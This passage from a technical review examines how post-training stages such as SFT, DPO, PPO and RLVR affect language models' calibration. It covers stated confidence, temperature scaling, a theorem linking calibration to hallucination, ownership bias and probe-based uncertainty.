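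A single temperature also applies the same kind of correction to all of a model's probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that it therefore can't correct errors that differ between subjects or between classes of answer. Developers also have to fit it on questions like those the model will be used on. A single temperature also can't make confidence better at picking out wrong answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, using the stated confidence of a model trained with RLVR. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best-fitting temperature was about 47.9. It squeezed scores between 0.5 and 1 into a band from 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order, so it didn't help decide which questions the model should decline to answer.

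One commenter in the March thread accepted Christiano's account but thought it didn't explain why, in GPT-4's second plot, calibration is much better for probabilities of 10–40% than for those of 60–90%. If only two options were ever plausible, simple sharpening couldn't produce that pattern, because an option at 70% would always be paired with one at 30%, and both would be wrong by the same amount.

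Sharpening can produce an uneven calibration plot when questions have four plausible options. Suppose training sharpened a calibrated model so that a temperature of 2.5 would exactly undo the change. When the sharpened model gives the options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the top option is right only 42% of the time, a gap of 28 points. When it gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the true frequencies are about 0.31, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, and no gap is larger than 9 points. The uneven plot is therefore compatible with sharpening, though it isn't evidence for it. Testing this explanation would require the probabilities for individual questions, which OpenAI did not publish.

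### Asking the model how sure it is

A model whose answer probabilities are no longer forecasts might still be able to give a forecast in words. Christiano guessed that this would work much worse than reading the base model's probabilities, and that RLHF would make little difference to how well it worked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the related question of whether an assistant's stated confidence is better calibrated than its own answer probabilities.

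They used ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, and asked for short written answers to questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. Because many companies didn't release token probabilities, the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked for one guess with a probability, or for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess that the model rated highest. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

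| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, from ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence did better on all three datasets, and asking for four guesses helped a lot on the harder two. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern, with ECE on SciQ falling from 0.256 to 0.065 when it gave four guesses. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve calibration. Results for other models were mixed. With one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence had a higher ECE on SciQ than its answer probabilities, at 0.265 against 0.216. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, stated confidence halved the ECE but was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

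Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature to GPT-4's answer probabilities, which lowered the ECE on SciQ only from 0.219 to 0.165. The sampling method may explain why the improvement was so small. If all ten sampled answers agree, the estimated probability is 1, whether the true probability is 0.9 or 0.9999. Raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1, so a temperature can't correct the answers on which the model seems most sure. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem because they could read the probabilities directly.

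Llama was the only model in the study with a public base version. Its answer probabilities were generally better calibrated before post-training than after, which reproduces OpenAI's finding on a model that outsiders can inspect. But like OpenAI's plots, this comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study also didn't compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show that RLHF taught models to state their confidence well.

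All five assistants are now obsolete, and later evidence has weakened the advice to "just ask" a model for its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites later work in which stated confidence was itself prone to overconfidence, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty. The poor results of more recent models on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. The results from Tian and colleagues still support the narrower claim that an assistant's stated confidence can be much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, so poorly calibrated answer probabilities don't prove that it has no usable estimate of its own uncertainty.

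### Why a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods

Christiano reads the loss of calibration as a side effect of giving the best answer. A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) suggests another way a more useful model could be less calibrated. It concerns facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't work out such facts from others, so it can learn only the ones that appear in its training data.

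Their argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, she should expect about 20% of her next sightings to be of new species. In the same way, if 20% of the training documents contain a lunch fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of future documents about lunch will contain facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen statements. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With high probability,

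hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

If the share is 20% and the small terms are negligible, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 20% of the time when it produces such facts. A model that hallucinates only 5% of the time must have a miscalibration of at least 0.15. A badly calibrated model can also hallucinate constantly, so miscalibration doesn't imply a low hallucination rate.

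For simplicity, the proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, each document has at most one fact, no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and the model writes without a prompt. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times. Most real references to books and articles appear in more than one place, so invented ones may have a different cause.

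Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". They point out that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly, because people usually admit ignorance less often than that. A developer who teaches a model to abstain is therefore deliberately making it less calibrated as a predictor of text.

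This "calibration" compares how often a model produces a statement with how often such statements occur in text, whereas OpenAI's plots compare the probability the model gives an answer letter with how often that letter is right. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the plots as consistent with their theory, but warned in the caption that they come from a multiple-choice test, not free generation. The later paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no "I don't know" option. That theorem's lower limit on errors has no term for miscalibration, so giving up calibration doesn't lower the limit. The trade-off is a reason to accept some loss of calibration when a model writes freely about obscure facts, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4's probabilities for A, B, C and D changed.

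## Which training step lowers calibration, and whether the model's uncertainty survives

OpenAI released no calibration plot for GPT-4 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but before PPO. To find out which step lowers calibration, researchers have had to use open models, either training them one stage at a time or testing intermediate checkpoints that developers released. Their conclusions appear to conflict. Some find that SFT lowers calibration and RLHF does almost no harm, while others find that models stay calibrated through SFT and lose calibration during preference training.

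### How supervised fine-tuning can lower calibration

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on two sets of example answers, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated the first set, Alpaca, from 175 seed tasks, and thousands of volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant. The researchers then measured ECE on predicting ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions.

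Fine-tuning generally raised ECE while accuracy stayed about the same, and Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did. More passes through the data usually made calibration worse. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one pass but lost that advantage in later ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's answers are too similar to one another. This is plausible, but a machine wrote Alpaca's answers and people wrote OpenAssistant's, so the comparison can't show whether similarity is the cause.

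They then ran PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model for three epochs and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is the main evidence that RLHF does not lower calibration, but it is fairly weak. The PPO run used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones, and LoRA limited the damage to calibration in their SFT runs. The preference rankings also came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

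SFT can hurt calibration even though it uses the same log loss as pre-training, because log loss rewards correct probabilities only on the text a model trains on. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) showed this with a deliberately trivial task, in which each question names an English word and the model picks the matching option out of four. They trained Llama-1 7B to produce the right letter, and it reached 100% accuracy, so complete certainty was well calibrated on this task. But the model also became overconfident on MMLU, though the training had given it no knowledge relevant to those questions.

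Training on format alone did not have this effect. When He and colleagues applied the SFT loss only to the opening bracket of "(A)" and not to the letter, calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model with worked examples. DPO gave the same result when the two responses in a pair had the same letter and differed only in wording, such as "(A)" and "It's (A)". DPO on pairs with different letters caused the worst overconfidence. In this experiment, SFT and DPO harmed calibration only when they trained the model to choose between answers.

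He and colleagues use the same distinction to split the probability of a letter into two parts:

P(letter) = P(letter, if the reply opens with a letter) × P(reply opens with a letter)

If a base model would open only half its replies with a letter, and 80% of those with A, then A gets a probability of 0.4 and the model looks underconfident. This happened to the Llama base models on MMLU without worked examples. With five examples, they learned the format and their confidence came into line with their accuracy. The assistants Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat were overconfident with or without examples. A comparison that leaves out the examples can make a base model look much worse calibrated than it is.

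### Evidence against preference training

He and colleagues also tested two series of released checkpoints on MMLU. In AlpacaFarm, which starts from Llama-1 7B, average confidence rose after SFT and again after PPO. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, average confidence did not change after SFT but rose sharply after DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

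Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar split among Mistral models on open questions. Confidence on such questions can't be measured by the probability of a single answer letter, so the researchers drew 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group. By this measure, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

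The researchers' explanation extends the argument from log loss. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, across all its wordings, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making all those wordings less likely. To do that token by token, it needs some information about which answer it will give before it starts writing. The researchers trained small add-ons to predict Qwen2.5 models' answers to GSM8K maths questions, and the models' calibration was better in the cases where the add-ons could easily do this.

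The theory predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't tell in advance which answer it will reach. As predicted, base models that reasoned through GSM8K were badly calibrated, but they erred toward underconfidence. The most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a small plurality of the samples. So a model can lose calibration without post-training, and a fair test must have the base model and the assistant answer in the same style.

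Across more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and many of the finished assistants were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, but most of these comparisons cover all of post-training, and the only one that separates the stages uses DPO, not reinforcement learning. Their theory gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after RLHF, but it doesn't predict that RLHF will make calibration worse.

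Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, go further and argue that SFT produces calibrated confidence while PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO, produce overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-4B, an assistant that had already been through GRPO, on seven benchmarks and tested it on the same seven. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, it was the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. These are the averages:

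| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Further SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Further GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Further DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did far better than GRPO and DPO, but neither of those raised ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute their small improvements to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more reliable. The fall in AUROC after DPO is the only evidence that confidence became less reliable. The experiment also favours SFT, because log loss should calibrate a model on the tasks it trains on, whereas ordinary SFT uses general conversations and developers hope that calibration carries over to exams.

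This explains much of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who trained on chat data and tested on something else. The starting points also differ. Zhu and colleagues applied a light form of PPO to a model that SFT had already damaged, while SFT left the Mistral model with good calibration, which DPO then destroyed. Both Nakkiran and colleagues and He and colleagues used Mistral models from the Zephyr project, so their agreement about SFT and DPO is less independent than it looks.

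### Following one model through every stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested all four checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
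|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

The last column shows that the same level of confidence became less reliable at each stage. This is more informative than the frequency of confident errors, which would rise in any model that grew more confident, even with good reason. It doesn't prove that the final model is overconfident in absolute terms, because the average is a geometric mean over tokens. A three-token answer at the threshold has a total probability of about 0.86, so a calibrated model could get up to 14% of such answers wrong.

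All three training steps increased the number of confident errors. SFT quadrupled it, DPO added the most (363), and RLVR added another 231. The steps were applied in a fixed order, so the checkpoints can't show what DPO would have done if applied directly to the base model.

On the Zephyr checkpoints, the effect of SFT on the same count depends on the threshold. At 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model tended to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words with many alternatives pulled its average probability below 0.95. At 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, compared with the base model's 1,341.

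Huang and colleagues explain the effect of DPO through its loss,

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

where Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and β is a constant. The slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. The loss therefore always rewards a wider gap, even when the model has no knowledge that favours either response. The push fades quickly, though. At βΔ = 4 it is less than 4% of its strength at βΔ = 0.

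To test this, they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs, with and without a cap on the gap. Without the cap, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the cap, there were 1,559 confident errors after the eighth epoch, and accuracy held steady. But the cap had prevented only 39 confident errors after the first epoch, so the unlimited gap does harm in long training runs but explains few of the confident errors in short ones.

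### The chat format and the model's own answers

Assistants usually see questions inside a chat format that marks the user's turn and their own, while base models see plain text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of the format from that of training by testing assistants both ways on MMLU. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Base | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat format |
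|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the chat format accounts for about a sixth of the increase. The figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.074. The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but its values fit an ECE for the chosen answer alone. At Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58.1%, even complete certainty in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.21 over all four options.

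The format matters more on open questions. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the excess of confident errors over the base model shrank by about half for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. A clear excess remained in all three, so the format explains only part of the increase. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their counts don't support that for Qwen3-8B or LLaMA-3-8B.

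Lower accuracy can also raise ECE. In the main results from Huang and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B assistant got 45.6% of the questions right, compared with 55.3% for the base model, and ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. If confidence had stayed the same, the lost accuracy would have added only about 0.10 to ECE. In an appendix to the same paper, however, the assistants are more accurate than their base models on the same datasets, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In the MMLU comparison, all six assistants were more accurate than their base models and still had higher ECEs.

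*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also identifies an "ownership bias". The researchers showed assistants a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the user's message or the assistant's own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the assistant's own, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect was large in Qwen3 30B and small in Llama 3.1 70B. Presenting a model's answer as the user's was enough to improve calibration. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show which training step creates the bias, or whether training creates it at all.

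### Whether the uncertainty is lost or only rescaled

Suppose a base model gives three groups of answers confidences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and each group is right that often. If training changes these to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, ECE becomes large, but a developer can check how often each group is right and restore the old numbers. If training changes them all to 0.97, no adjustment can separate the groups again. AUROC stays the same in the first case and falls to 0.5 in the second, so only a fall in AUROC indicates lost information. When Xie and colleagues applied DPO, ECE on GSM8K even improved, from 0.069 to 0.047, while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

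Adjusting the temperature can improve calibration, which suggests that much of the change on multiple-choice tests is rescaling. Kadavath et al. had used a single temperature of 2.5 for every test. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, He et al. instead fitted a temperature for each task, choosing the value that brought the model's probabilities closest to those of its base model on five example questions. This was the only method they tried that improved calibration on all seven tasks. The best temperatures ranged from 1.25 on OpenBookQA, a science test, to 3.62 on a test of recognising toxic comments, so post-training had sharpened the model's probabilities much more on some tasks than on others.

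The repair didn't improve calibration on every MMLU subject. ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.048 on professional law but rose from 0.086 to 0.190 on high school biology. He and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the assistant ranks its answers as well as the base model does. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, a 2025 method, likewise uses a base model's probabilities to correct an assistant's.

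Xie and colleagues tested a system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. Yet when each model looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 7.9 points with the original and 8.3 points after SFT. The original model's sharpened confidence made it hard to choose a threshold, but it still identified the questions that needed help almost as well as it did after SFT.

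The strongest evidence that uncertainty is lost comes from Huang and colleagues. They drew ten answers to each question and calculated semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning and zero when they all agree. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in assistants, barely better than chance. When an assistant repeats the same false name every time, semantic entropy is zero and doesn't reveal that the assistant is guessing.

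That figure may exaggerate the loss. It is unclear which questions it covers, and similar results in the appendix (0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B) include only answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. Nearly all the samples agree in that range, so counting disagreements reveals little, a problem that also affected the ten-sample estimates of Tian and colleagues. On the same answers, the probabilities themselves had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen, so they still held some information that sampling missed, though not enough to fix the problem. Discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

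Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. For Mistral-7B, a probe near the last layer had an AUROC of 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten epochs of it, so even this much preference training barely changed how well a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones. But the probes learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, so they show that the information is still in the network, not that the model uses it when it answers.
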